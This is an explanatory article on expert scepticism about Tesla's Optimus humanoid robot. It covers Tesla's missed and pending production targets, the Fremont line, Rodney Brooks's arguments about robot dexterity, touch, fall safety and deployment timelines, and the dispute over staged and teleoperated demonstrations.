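# Expert scepticism about Tesla's Optimus and humanoid robots

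## What Tesla has promised for Optimus and what exists in December 2026

Optimus is a humanoid robot that Tesla, the American electric car maker, is developing. Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people, usually with two arms, two hands, a torso and two legs. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced the project in 2021, and Tesla showed a first prototype in 2022. Musk expects Optimus to take over most of the physical work that people now do, first in factories and later in homes, and to become Tesla's main business. Many roboticists and some financial analysts doubt that this will happen soon, or with a humanoid robot. By early December 2026, Tesla had begun building Optimus on a new production line in Fremont, California, but had not yet delivered one to an outside customer or published how many it was making.

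### One robot for many tasks

Most robots that earn money today do a narrow job in a place arranged for them. According to Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots*, Amazon spent ten years refitting its warehouses around industrial robots without heads, arms or legs, and now runs more than a million of them, saving an estimated $4 billion a year.

Tesla wants a single machine that can do almost anything. On Tesla's (2026) July results call, Musk said the goal was a robot that performs a task after someone asks for it or shows it a video, "without any programming", and that no one had ever achieved this. A general-purpose robot could in principle sell to nearly every employer and household, not only to those who need a specific job done, such as stacking boxes. The maker could then spread the cost of design, tooling and software over millions of identical units.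 Price also matters a great deal to this plan. Prof G Media put the present cost of making a humanoid at $100,000 to $200,000. 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese account of Tesla's annual meeting in December, reports that the company said the cost of making Optimus was approaching the expected cost of its Cybercab, a two-seat driverless car that it offers for $29,990.

Supporters of the human shape point out that people have built workplaces and homes to fit human bodies, so a robot with the same body could work there without alterations. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, also argued on the July call that a robot with human form and function can learn from watching humans, which "opens up the entire world to provide data".

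A robot is autonomous during a task if its own software does the task and no person steers it. Teleoperation means that a person controls the robot from a distance for all or part of the task. Both can look the same on film as a robot replaying a fixed routine. In July, Musk told investors that his competitors' impressive online demonstrations were "pre-programmed or remote controlled". Deployment means regular use of a robot for real work, which excludes demonstrations and trials.

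### How much of Tesla's future rests on the robot

Musk said in July that Optimus would be "the biggest product ever". At the annual meeting on 3 December 2026, he said he expected humanoid robots to bring in 80% of Tesla's revenue in the long run, the Cybercab 15% and everything else 5%, according to 肖's *马斯克重磅表态* (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) noted that Tesla declares no Optimus revenue, so the robot's current share is either nil or too small to report. Cars supplied about 73% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, based on figures in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

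Musk attached neither a date nor a total to the forecast, but its size can be roughly estimated from Tesla's revenue, which was about $104 billion over the twelve months to June 2026. If the existing businesses stayed at that level and came to make up the 5%, total revenue would be about $2.1 trillion a year, and Optimus's 80% would be about $1.7 trillion. Both figures would be smaller if car sales shrank. KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet*, a CNN story, cites a Barclays forecast of $200 billion for the entire humanoid market in 2035 and a Morgan Stanley forecast of $5 trillion in 2050. Goldman Sachs, cited by Prof G Media, expects only $38 billion by 2035. The two forecasts for 2035 differ by a factor of five, so none of these numbers is very reliable. But even the higher one is only about an eighth of the revenue Optimus would need on these assumptions.

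Tesla's shareholders are already bearing the cost of developing Optimus. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, reported that Tesla's third-quarter research spending rose by about 69% in a year to $2.76 billion, while operating profit fell by 56% to $718 million. The research spending also covers self-driving software and other products, and Tesla does not report Optimus's share separately.

### The record of targets

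Critics most often quote a promise Musk made in 2024. According to Fortune (2026), he said that "low production" of Optimus would begin by 2025 for use in Tesla's own factories and that "high production" would "hopefully" follow in 2026, so that other companies could use the robots too. In January 2025 he set a target of roughly 10,000 robots within the year. Electrek reported that Tesla missed it entirely, and Musk conceded in January 2026 that no Optimus was yet doing useful work in the company's factories. Later in 2026 he declined to set any production target for the year.

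| Date | Announcement or target | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Musk announces a humanoid robot and expects a prototype in 2022 | Met |
| September 2022 | Tesla shows its first prototype | Parts of the design were still changing in October 2026 |
| 2024 | Low production for Tesla's factories in 2025; "hopefully" high production for other companies in 2026 | Missed: no useful factory work by January 2026, and no outside deliveries in 2026 |
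| January 2025 | Roughly 10,000 robots in 2025 | Missed |
| 28 January 2026 | Tesla will end the Model S and Model X and give their Fremont lines to Optimus, with a target of a million robots a year | Tesla has removed the car lines and installed most of the robot line; it is far from the target rate |
| July 2026 | Production will start in 2026 | Met: Tesla reported the start on 21 October |
| 21 October 2026 | Deliveries to outside companies will start around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
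| 3 December 2026 | A "very useful robot", in production at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

Tesla showed its first prototype on time and met its July 2026 forecast for the start of production. It missed its earlier targets for how many robots it would build and what they would do, and its two targets for late 2027 are of the same kind. It has also delayed unveilings. Electrek reported in 2026 that Tesla had again put off showing Gen 3, the third generation of the robot. In 2024, Tesla forecast sales to other companies within two years. In December 2026, the forecast date is still about a year away, so the wait has shortened, but by less than the time that has passed.

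None of this shows that the new date is wrong. Tesla did not have a production line for the robot in 2024 and it has one now. It has also delivered late before. In 2017, as Fortune noted, Musk pushed staff through what he called "production hell" to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week, and the company reached that rate in mid-2018, about half a year late. That precedent is weaker than it looks because, as Musk said on the July call, a new electric car can use wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing suppliers. For Optimus, he said, "there is no supply chain", so Tesla has had to create one or make the parts itself.

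### The Fremont line

Tesla announced the conversion of the Fremont lines on its results call of 28 January 2026. MarketBeat's (2026) summary of the call reports a target of a million robots a year and a warning from executives that output would grow slowly at first and would not immediately matter to the company's results. The rest of the plant would keep making the Model 3 and Model Y, according to CBS News' *Tesla will end Model S and X production*. Tesla's first-quarter report, *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), still listed the robot line as under construction. By July Tesla had removed the car lines and was installing the robot line in their place.

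Production began in the autumn. Owens (2026) reported in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that Musk spoke of "early production" on the third-quarter call of 21 October and said the "vast majority" of the line was in place. Tesla described the first units as its first production-quality humanoids and said that both the design and how it was built might still change.

The figure of a million a year is the line's design capacity, which is what it could make if everything ran as planned. That would be about one robot every 30 seconds around the clock. Actual output can be far lower, because of a shortage of buyers as well as a shortage of parts. Tesla prints the warning "Installed capacity ≠ current production rate" under the capacity table in its quarterly reports. In late 2025 it listed a capacity of 100,000 a year for the Model S and Model X together, and it lists more than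 125,000 for its Cybertruck pickup. In the four quarters to March 2026 it built about 50,500 vehicles of all models other than the Model 3 and Model Y, which is less than a quarter of those two capacities combined.

Outsiders cannot make even this comparison for Optimus, because the third-quarter report gives no production rate and its capacity table labels the robot "Early Ramp" without an annual figure, as EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) pointed out. Tesla did not disclose orders either. The figure of one million therefore comes from executives' statements about the line's design, and Tesla could have built a few dozen robots there or a few thousand.

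Musk expects the line to need "a year, maybe longer" to reach 20,000 robots a week. He says output will follow an S-curve, with a long flat stretch at the start, because almost every part is new. Each robot has about 10,000 parts, and the supply of the scarcest one limits how fast Tesla can build them. One scarce part is the harmonic reducer, a compact precision gear that turns the fast spin of a small motor into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A million robots would need about 14 million of these gears, according to figures from the December meeting that 肖 reported, which is roughly six times world production. If Tesla bought the entire world supply at that level, it could build around 170,000 robots a year. When a shareholder raised the problem, Musk said Tesla was developing its own way of making the gears, but he named no suppliers.

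Tesla's first robots are not for sale. The company said in July that they would go to what it calls the Optimus Academy, where they will practise tasks and produce training data. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Tesla wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots for this purpose. At full capacity the line would make that many in a week or less. Tesla could therefore make many robots in 2027 without deploying any, and a production count alone, if the company published one, would not show whether the robot is useful.

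Musk's promises for the end of 2027 have varied somewhat. In October he said that the robot's AI, electromechanical design and durability all still needed work, and that he expected to solve these problems around the end of 2027. Deliveries to other companies would start then, for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or continuous, and he said investors should not expect large sales within the year. Six weeks later he told shareholders to expect "a very useful robot and one that is made at scale" in roughly the fourth quarter of 2027, and said that Optimus could reach homes in about a year. He did not define "at scale" or say that Fremont would reach a million robots a year in 2027. If the October account is right, the design will be settled at about the time mass production is supposed to be under way, which leaves almost no time for the slow start that Musk himself predicts. Tesla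 expects to open a second factory in Texas around the summer of 2027 and eventually to build ten million robots a year there, but that factory depends on the same unfinished design.

### What the sceptics doubt

The sceptics raise three questions, and people who agree on one may disagree on another. The first is whether Tesla's dates are credible. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum company iRobot, wrote in September 2025 that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. (Dexterity is the ability to grasp, turn and use many kinds of objects, including unfamiliar ones.) The second is whether current methods, which train a robot largely on recordings of people doing tasks, can produce dexterity at all. Dieter Fox, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who used to lead robotics research at the chip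 maker Nvidia, told Prof G Media that the field lacks enough data and that enough data might still not produce capable robots. The third is whether a useful robot should be shaped like a person. RJ Scaringe, who runs the electric-car maker Rivian and chairs a company that builds factory robots, told CNN that "legs are unnecessary in a manufacturing plant". Scaringe is a competitor with a legless product to sell, but that does not affect whether the objection is right. Tesla could be years late and still be right about how to train the robot, and if the training worked just as well on a machine with wheels, that would support Tesla's methods but weaken the case for a human shape.

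## Rodney Brooks's case against today's humanoid robots

Brooks doubts the timelines, training methods and human shape of today's humanoids, and he has spent decades building such robots himself. His research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began work in 1992 on Cog, a humanoid meant to learn from the world around it. In 2008 he co-founded Rethink Robotics, which delivered thousands of robots called Baxter and Sawyer to factories. They had a head, a torso and arms but could not walk. *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, a New York Times profile by Fernholz, reports that industry observers think the company never took off because its safety features made the robots less precise. Brooks blames a design unfamiliar to buyers.

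Brooks's current company, Robust.AI, builds wheeled carts that work alongside people in warehouses, so he competes with humanoid makers for investors' money. In his September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he complains that venture capitalists have asked him why he bothers with wheels when humanoids will take over most human jobs within two years.

### Why the hands matter

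Humanoid companies promise a robot that can take over a person's job without the employer changing how the work is done. If the robot can do only part of the job, the employer has to reorganise the rest, and a cheaper special-purpose machine may do just as well. Brooks concludes that humanoids make economic sense only if their hands are about as good as human hands.

Robot hands are far from that. In 1961 Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, got a computer-controlled arm to stack blocks, and researchers have struggled with robot manipulation ever since. The most common robot hand is still the parallel jaw gripper, which dates from the mid-1960s and has two fingers that slide together and apart. Brooks says no one has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

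Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, told Fernholz that general-purpose robots can be valuable without human-level dexterity. Agility makes a humanoid called Digit for warehouses, where a robot that only moved boxes could pay for itself. Brooks's premise is more damaging to Tesla, whose plan depends on one robot doing almost any job. A robot limited to boxes would also compete with every other machine that moves them.

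### What earlier AI systems had to work with

Most humanoid companies hope to get dexterity from end-to-end learning, in which one system is trained to turn raw input into output with few hand-written steps between. This approach transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language models such as ChatGPT. Brooks argues that in all three cases engineers first prepared the input carefully, using what they knew about how people hear, see and write.

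Speech software typically measures the sound about 16,000 times a second, boosts the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cuts the signal into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and splits each slice into frequency bands. Much of this comes from telephone engineers, who worked out how far they could compress a voice before the listener stopped understanding it. Image software arranges the pixels in a grid and looks for the same small patterns everywhere in the picture. Kunihiko Fukushima, who pioneered that design in the 1970s, took the idea from studies of the brains of cats and monkeys. A language model breaks text into words and word fragments from a set of about 50,000, then turns each into a list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3) that reflects how people use it.

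Nobody has done comparable work for touch. Microphones, cameras and writing let people record sounds, images and speech and send them to someone far away, but there is no established way to record what a hand feels and play it back to another person. Engineers therefore do not know which parts of the touch signal a robot would need.

The language example is the weakest of the three. Brooks explains that the computer learns the word fragments and their numbers from the text, so people supplied a general scheme but little knowledge of any language. He says only that the next success is likely to need the same kind of preparation, which seems about right, since three examples cannot prove that it will.

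He objects more directly to the training data. When he wrote the essay, Tesla and Figure, an American humanoid start-up, were both planning to train their robots mainly on video of people doing tasks. Video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Two grips on an egg can look the same on film even when one is about to crack it. In a talk that month, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks (2025) said the real problem in robotics is deciding which forces to apply, not specifying motions, as newcomers think. The motions follow from the forces and from whatever the robot is touching.

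He also suspects that companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. A robot usually learns a policy, a rule that turns the current sensor readings directly into the next action. Brooks thinks people often follow a plan instead and use touch to adjust it as they go. If so, a robot would have to learn both how to plan and how touch should change the plan.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) was confident that both criticisms would hold for at least ten years. He was less sure of his further suspicion that learning may be the wrong approach altogether. His confidence about the data has a clear basis, but for the point about plans, the essay offers only his own experience and some research on human touch. A policy that keeps track of what it has already done might learn something like a plan without anyone designing one.

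### How much touch matters

Brooks cites as evidence two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numbed and she takes about four times as long, roughly 28 seconds. She repeatedly fails to get a match out of the box, fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles with the match she finally gets hold of.

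But she does light it, so the videos show only that touch makes the task much easier. They also don't test vision alone, because she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles. A reader called Oliver, who researches robot manipulation, commented under Brooks's essay that the woman had relied on touch all her life and still needed only about 20 seconds to find another way. Oliver thought that with practice she would do about as well with numb fingertips as without. Oliver's group had also built robot hands that handle objects reliably without sensors, because their soft material adapts to whatever they hold. Even so, Oliver agreed with Brooks's wider argument and expected touch to matter eventually.

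Brooks also points out that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force. These numbers show how much information people have and robots lack, but an engineer cannot use them to work out how many sensors a robot would need.

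Another reader brought up a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. She is a better comparison for a robot than someone whose fingers have just gone numb, because she never learned to depend on touch. Brooks replied that videos of her show dexterity very different from other people's and well short of what factory work or nursing demands. He added that nobody without touch can reach into a bag, recognise several unseen objects and pull out the right one. This is a good answer to anyone who promises a robot that can do every manual job, but it is less effective against a company that needs a robot for jobs where everything is in view.

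A third reader suggested that robots could make up for the missing sense of touch with infrared, ultrasound, accelerometers and other sensors. Brooks did not object, and said he was only arguing that ordinary colour cameras would not be enough. This makes his claim much narrower, since a company that succeeded after adding touch sensors to its robot's hands would have taken his advice. He insists, however, that some of the sensors must be in the skin, because measuring forces at the motors would miss too much. He also praised an MIT experiment in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed to it and controls the robot's fingers while its touch sensors record each contact.

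A reader asked Brooks why enough video could not teach robots dexterity, as text alone had taught language models to master language. This may be the best objection to his argument, and he did not answer it. Sceptics once said that a computer could never master language from text alone, because people learn words by connecting them with things and feelings. Brooks admits in the essay that the language models' success surprised him.

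There are two reasons to doubt the comparison. A language model is trained on text and produces text, whereas a robot that learns from video has to produce forces, which its training data don't include. The text also already existed in enormous quantities, but humanoid companies mostly have to pay people to perform tasks and record them, as Brooks had pointed out in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* in May 2025. Neither reason is conclusive. A system might learn to infer forces from the way objects bend and squash on camera, though experiments will have to show whether it can do so well enough.

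### Holson's household Olympics

Companies also train robots by demonstration. A person teleoperates the robot through the same 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks at Robust.AI, wrote in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that operators generally cannot feel the forces at the robot's wrists or touch anything through its fingers, and can do little with the fingers except open and close them. He estimated that the resulting robots were accurate to about 1 to 3 cm, which is good enough for folding towels but not for putting a key in a lock.

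Brooks supports his case with this estimate, which was a guess from watching videos. In a footnote that Brooks leaves out, Holson says the limit probably comes from the remote control, not the learning system, and mentions a company whose robots were already working to within a centimetre. Filming people directly would avoid the clumsy controls but would still not record any forces.

Holson then set fifteen household tasks to push the field beyond these limits. They included hanging up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out, peeling an orange, and washing peanut butter off the robot's own hand. The robot had to work autonomously, in a single uncut video at normal speed, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson did. Brooks used the list to show how much a humanoid would have to do to match an eight-year-old.

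The list supported Brooks's argument only briefly, because within months one company had completed 11 of the 15 tasks with cameras and no force sensors, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Holson responded in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* with a harder set of tasks, including separating an egg with its own shell, sorting a hand of playing cards and putting a cover on a duvet.

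### The danger of a falling robot

Brooks also argues that legs make today's humanoids dangerous to people nearby, and would do so even if the robots had perfect dexterity. The robots use powerful motors to correct every wobble. If one falls anyway, its legs are still moving fast and can badly injure someone. When a reader suggested cutting the power as soon as a fall begins, Brooks replied that the limbs would keep moving and the heavy machine would still land on anyone underneath. Pressing a red stop button like those on industrial robots may also make a humanoid fall, if it needs power to balance.

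People who have stood next to a small humanoid may underestimate a large one. Doubling every dimension of a robot increases its mass eightfold. Brooks says the energy also rises eightfold, but that is too low for a fall. The energy of a fall is the robot's mass times gravity times the height its centre of mass drops. That height doubles too, so the energy rises 16 times. If a 10 kg robot's centre of mass drops 0.45 m, the fall releases about 44 joules. A robot twice the size would weigh 80 kg and drop 0.9 m, releasing about 706 joules. Even a robot scaled up by 50% would fall with about five times the energy.

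This calculation assumes that both robots have the same proportions and materials. Brooks noted in January 2026 that many companies were building lighter robots. But a light robot cannot carry much or support an elderly person getting out of bed, which is one of the main jobs people want humanoids for.

Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot. (Fernholz gives the distance as three feet, or about 0.9 metres.) Someone who appears to work for Agility replied under the essay that factories already keep many robots in work cells, areas that separate them from people, and that humanoids can work there too. The commenter also described as "conservative" a 24-month plan for a robot that could safely leave its cell in an industrial setting, which would mean around September 2027, counting from the essay. Brooks told the commenter not to hold their breath. In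 April 2026 Jonathan Hurst, Agility's co-founder, said the company had spent much of the previous two years making Digit safe in a warehouse, according to Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026).

Work cells would be enough for many of the dangerous and repetitive factory jobs that Tesla wants Optimus to do first, so the safety problem need not delay those jobs, but they would not help in a home. They also weaken the case for a human shape, since a robot behind a barrier does not have to fit in among people and could just as well have wheels or be bolted to the floor.

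### Brooks's forecasts

Brooks has published dated forecasts since 1 January 2018 and marks them himself every year. The ones that matter most for humanoids are below.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Dexterous robot hands will be generally available no earlier than 2030, and by 2040 | Open |
| January 2018 | A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help will arrive no earlier than 2028 | Brooks declared it correct in July 2026 |
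| January 2018 | Robots that carry parcels from a van into a house will be in use no earlier than 2028 | Brooks declared it correct in July 2026 |
| March 2025 | The dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036 | Open |
| September 2025 | The first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away | Open |

Brooks's two forecasts about robot hands are barely compatible. *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* forecasts that robots' dexterity will stay pathetic until at least 2036, which leaves about four years to meet his other forecast, that good hands will be generally available by 2040. Brooks's rule is that a robot technology needs at least ten years after its first laboratory demonstrations to become cheap and to work 99.9% of the time. By that rule, researchers would have to demonstrate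 real dexterity by about 2030, and in September 2025 he wrote that they were not yet close. His 2040 date therefore looks optimistic by his own standards. He marked it "I hope!" in 2018, and *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* left it unchanged in July 2026.

"Pathetic" is also hard to test. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that the dexterity of robots in real use "may improve markedly" within ten years and still be pathetic, so substantial progress would not prove him wrong. His September 2025 forecast is easier to refute, because one profitable deployment of humanoids with a little dexterity before September 2035 would be enough.

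In August 2026, Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, explained why he thinks other people's dates are too early. He says they confuse four processes that run at different speeds:

- Research takes 10 to 20 years, and sometimes far longer, to get from a new idea to a solid laboratory demonstration.
- Hype can spread within months.
- Mass adoption of a finished product typically takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
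- Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of widespread use.

By these figures, if Tesla finished a useful Optimus at the end of 2027, mass adoption would come in the late 2040s at the earliest, and the economic transformation that Musk predicts would come in the late 2090s or after. Brooks's main example is the self-driving car. In 1987 he first heard a talk about one driving on a German motorway, and Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco.

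A reader objected that these cycles are getting shorter, especially with AI. Brooks answered that people always think their own time is different. He may be right, but he chose the examples, and his scorecard contains an exception. He admits that he did not foresee the growth of the Falcon 9, a rocket made by SpaceX, which Musk also runs. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by January 2026, growth of 38% a year. Musk's companies can evidently scale up complicated hardware very fast, though the Falcon 9, unlike Optimus, was already a working product when that growth began.

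Brooks also failed to foresee that language models would be the next big thing in AI, though he correctly predicted that it would arrive no earlier than 2023. Most of his other errors were too optimistic. He had hoped to see a laboratory robot deliver a parcel to a front door by now, and he thought governments would pay for more research on robots for elderly people. His record is good, partly because many of his forecasts are of the form "no earlier than" and so can fail only if something arrives early.

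### Humanoids on wheels

Brooks expects plenty of successful robots within fifteen years, and he expects people to call them humanoids. He predicts that they will have wheels instead of feet and one to three arms. Some will have five-fingered hands, but many will have simple grippers or suction cups, and some will have extra cameras in their hands or pointing at the ground. Each kind will do a particular job. The suction cup is his model for this specialisation, because it has become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles while jointed hands have progressed very slowly. It works well because the soft cup adapts to the object, which leaves less for the software to do.

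This prediction makes his other forecasts harder to score. Suppose that in 2031 a company makes money from a robot with two arms, grippers and wheels, and calls it a humanoid. Brooks could say that he predicted this machine, while his opponents could say that a humanoid with some dexterity had become profitable four years before he thought possible. His opponents would have a point, because Brooks himself counts Baxter and Sawyer as humanoids although neither had legs.

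## From staged demonstrations to useful work

Brooks's forecasts are about robots in paid work, but almost everything the public has seen of Optimus is a demonstration. A demonstration shows that a robot did something once. An employer would also want to know whether a person was controlling it, whether it was repeating a fixed routine, how often it failed, whether it could handle unfamiliar objects, and whether anyone had edited the video.

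### What a film leaves out

A teleoperated demonstration can still show that the hardware is good enough for a job. If a person can fold a shirt by remotely controlling the robot's arms and fingers, the missing part is the software. A fixed routine proves less, because it works only while every object is in its expected place. Someone in the audience could check for a fixed routine by moving a cup a few centimetres.

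Tesla released a video to support Musk's claim that its latest Optimus could do daily tasks and hold conversations. In NYU's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot*, Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at the university, said that the only unbroken shot longer than a few seconds showed the robot walking slowly on flat ground, and that every other shot lasted two or three seconds. Roboticists require uncut footage in scientific papers, and Righetti takes the lack of a single shot covering a whole task as a sign that the robot does the task badly. His suspicion is reasonable, but promotional films usually have short shots, so the editing doesn't prove it. His comments also cover only that video, not Tesla's live events.

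Failures are the hardest thing to see in a demonstration video. If a robot succeeds at a task one time in five, makers who film ten attempts have an 89% chance of recording at least one success, which they can publish uncut. In a factory, the other attempts count too. A robot that handled a part every 30 seconds and dropped one in a hundred would make about ten mistakes in an eight-hour shift, and someone would have to correct each one. Holson's rules for his household tasks deal with steering and editing, but they would still let a team keep filming until the robot succeeded.

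### Optimus on stage, 2022 to 2024

Tesla first showed a walking Optimus on 30 September 2022. *Elon Musk debuts humanoid Tesla robot to cheering crowd* (Krisher and O'Brien, 2022) described a prototype with exposed wires that walked slowly onto the stage, turned and waved. Three men carried a newer version onstage. The more useful tasks, such as carrying boxes and placing a metal bar in what looked like a factory machine, appeared only on film. Musk said that the prototype had never before walked onstage without a tether. He added that it could do much more than the audience saw, but "we just didn't want it to fall on its face".

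Filip Piekniewski, an AI researcher, called the show a "complete and utter scam". That seems too harsh, since Tesla's staff said the project was six to eight months old and Musk had admitted it was fragile. Cynthia Yeung, a robotics expert, wrote that "none of this is cutting edge". Her criticism is easier to defend, because Honda had unveiled its humanoid Asimo more than two decades earlier and had shown it pouring liquid into a cup, also in a carefully staged demonstration. Tom Ryden, who ran the start-up incubator MassRobotics, said that impressive demonstrations of this kind had never led to an "actual use scenario".

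In February 2024 the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua noted that the previous Optimus video Musk had posted showed the engineer who was controlling the robot. In another video that year, the robot moved cylinders so slowly that Quartz asked whether a humanoid was the best way to do the job.

The dispute over teleoperation grew after "We, Robot", an event on 10 October 2024 at which Tesla also presented its driverless car. Guests played rock, paper, scissors with Optimus robots, took drinks from them and posed for photographs. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that people were apparently controlling some of the robots remotely, which Tesla had not advertised. Guests heard at least one robot say, "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous." The Los Angeles Times reported at the time that Tesla may have used operators because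 Musk asked late for the robots to be included.

The guests could therefore judge the robots' hardware but not their software. Investors and analysts complained that Musk had given few details, The Information reported. On the next earnings call Tesla took questions from only two analysts, and neither learned more.

### "Nobody was controlling it"

In July 2025 an Optimus scooped popcorn and waved at the opening of the Tesla Diner in Hollywood. Both actions are short and repetitive, so an operator, a script or a trained neural network could have produced them. The same year Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, shared a clip of an Optimus, and Futurism commented that a $16,000 humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree could do much more than vaguely point out where the kitchen was.

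Musk has denied that some Optimus demonstrations were teleoperated. In October 2025 he replied to a video of Optimus practising martial arts that its movements were "AI, not tele-operated". An Optimus also squared up to the actor Jared Leto at the premiere of the film *Tron: Ares* that month, and Musk told investors that "nobody was controlling it".

Both statements may well be true, but they only concern who was controlling the robot. A neural network can learn a fixed sequence of moves from recordings of a martial artist and then perform it without an operator. Kung fu requires balance and speed but no handling of objects, so even a fully autonomous performance would reveal little about whether Optimus could do a factory job.

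Two months later an Optimus fell over while handing out water bottles at a Tesla event in Miami called "Autonomy Visualized". A video shows it knocking bottles off a table, raising both hands towards its head and toppling backwards. Some viewers thought the gesture looked like a person taking off a virtual-reality headset, which would mean an operator had been controlling the robot and had stopped without disconnecting it. Tesla did not immediately respond when Quiroz-Gutierrez asked for comment.

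The video does not prove that an operator was controlling the robot. Tesla has trained its robots using workers in motion-capture suits and headsets, so a network could conceivably have learned the gesture from those recordings, though an operator is the simpler explanation. Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026) says that the robots Tesla had shown handing out water relied heavily on teleoperation, but it gives no evidence for this.

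### The video Musk promised

Musk himself has criticised other companies' staged demonstrations. In 2022 he said that the robots in flashy demonstrations were "missing a brain". On the October 2026 results call he argued that many humanoids only run scripted routines that would not work in the real world. Lambert reported that Musk also promised a video, within a month or two, of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had pre-programmed.

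That gave Tesla until about 21 December. On 19 November Musk again said the demonstration might take "one or two months", which moved the latest date to mid-January 2027, according to IT之家's *马斯克：预计未来12-18个月Optimus人形机器人能做家务劳动* (2026). He said the demonstration had to be authentic and would show how the robot really behaves when people interact with it in daily life.

The video had apparently not appeared by early December, although Tesla and Musk showed several other things that are easy to mistake for it:

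- **Groktimus.** At the start of December Musk gave a live demonstration of software that combines Tesla's vision technology with Grok, the AI model from his company SpaceX. It controls a computer in real time and plays games, as 함 (2026), in *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속*, explained. No robot handles anything.
- **The hand film.** On 5 December Tesla's British branch posted a film of a five-fingered hand that fits parts into a watch, picks up a raspberry, rolls a coin across its fingers and adds the last card to a house of cards. 박 (2026), in *테슬라 로봇 손, 시계 조립하고 산딸기도 살며시*, presumed that it was a concept video. If a real hand had picked up the raspberry on its own, it would have answered part of Brooks's argument about touch.
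- **The London display.** On 5 and 6 December an Optimus waved to visitors at Battersea Power Station and handled objects on a table. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla Optimus makes its UK public debut at Battersea Power Station* (2026) called this a staged demonstration and cited reports that the robot was version 2.5, which is older than Gen 3.

Tesla had also planned to demonstrate Gen 3 live at the Humanoids Summit in San Mateo, California, on 1 and 2 December. Even if that trade-show demonstration went ahead, it would not be the everyday interaction that Musk described.

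### Work in Tesla's own factories

Tesla said in June 2024 that two Optimus robots were "performing tasks in the factory autonomously". In January 2025 Musk said he was confident that several thousand would be doing "useful things" by the end of the year. On Tesla's results call in January 2026, a questioner asked how many were doing production work, in which roles and with what effect on output. Musk gave no number. He said that Optimus was still in research and development and had done "some basic tasks in the factory", but was "not in usage in our factories in a material way", and that its main purpose there was to learn.

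Electrek reported this as an admission that no Optimus was doing "useful work" (the site's words, not Musk's) and said the answer directly contradicted years of claims. The 2024 claim could still be true, because two robots might have done a few tasks and then gone out of use, as Musk says happens when a new version arrives. His 2025 forecast plainly failed.

The evidence since then is thin. In November 2026 IT之家 cited reports that Fremont was making several hundred robots a week, about ten times its second-quarter output, and that Tesla was using them in the Optimus Academy and on its production lines. 宋 (2026), in *特斯拉人形机器人或迎新进展*, gave the same output figure but said the robots in the factories were there to collect training data. Neither report specifies a task, working hours or a failure rate. The robots may be doing real work, but both reports are also consistent with Musk's January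 description of the robots as mainly learning.

Tesla needs a lot of that practice. Stanciuc (2026), in *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*, reported that the company lacks training data for the robot. At 300 robots a week, Tesla would take about eight months to build 10,000, the minimum it wants for the Academy.

In November, even Musk expected Optimus to need another 12 to 18 months before it could take out the rubbish, wash dishes and put them in a cupboard. That would be between November 2027 and May 2028. In October he said that Tesla still had to make sure the robot would not wear out after a month of use. A breakdown would be a nuisance in any workplace because a 70 kg robot without wheels has to be carried out "like a body", as Musk put it in July.

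### Humanoids at work elsewhere

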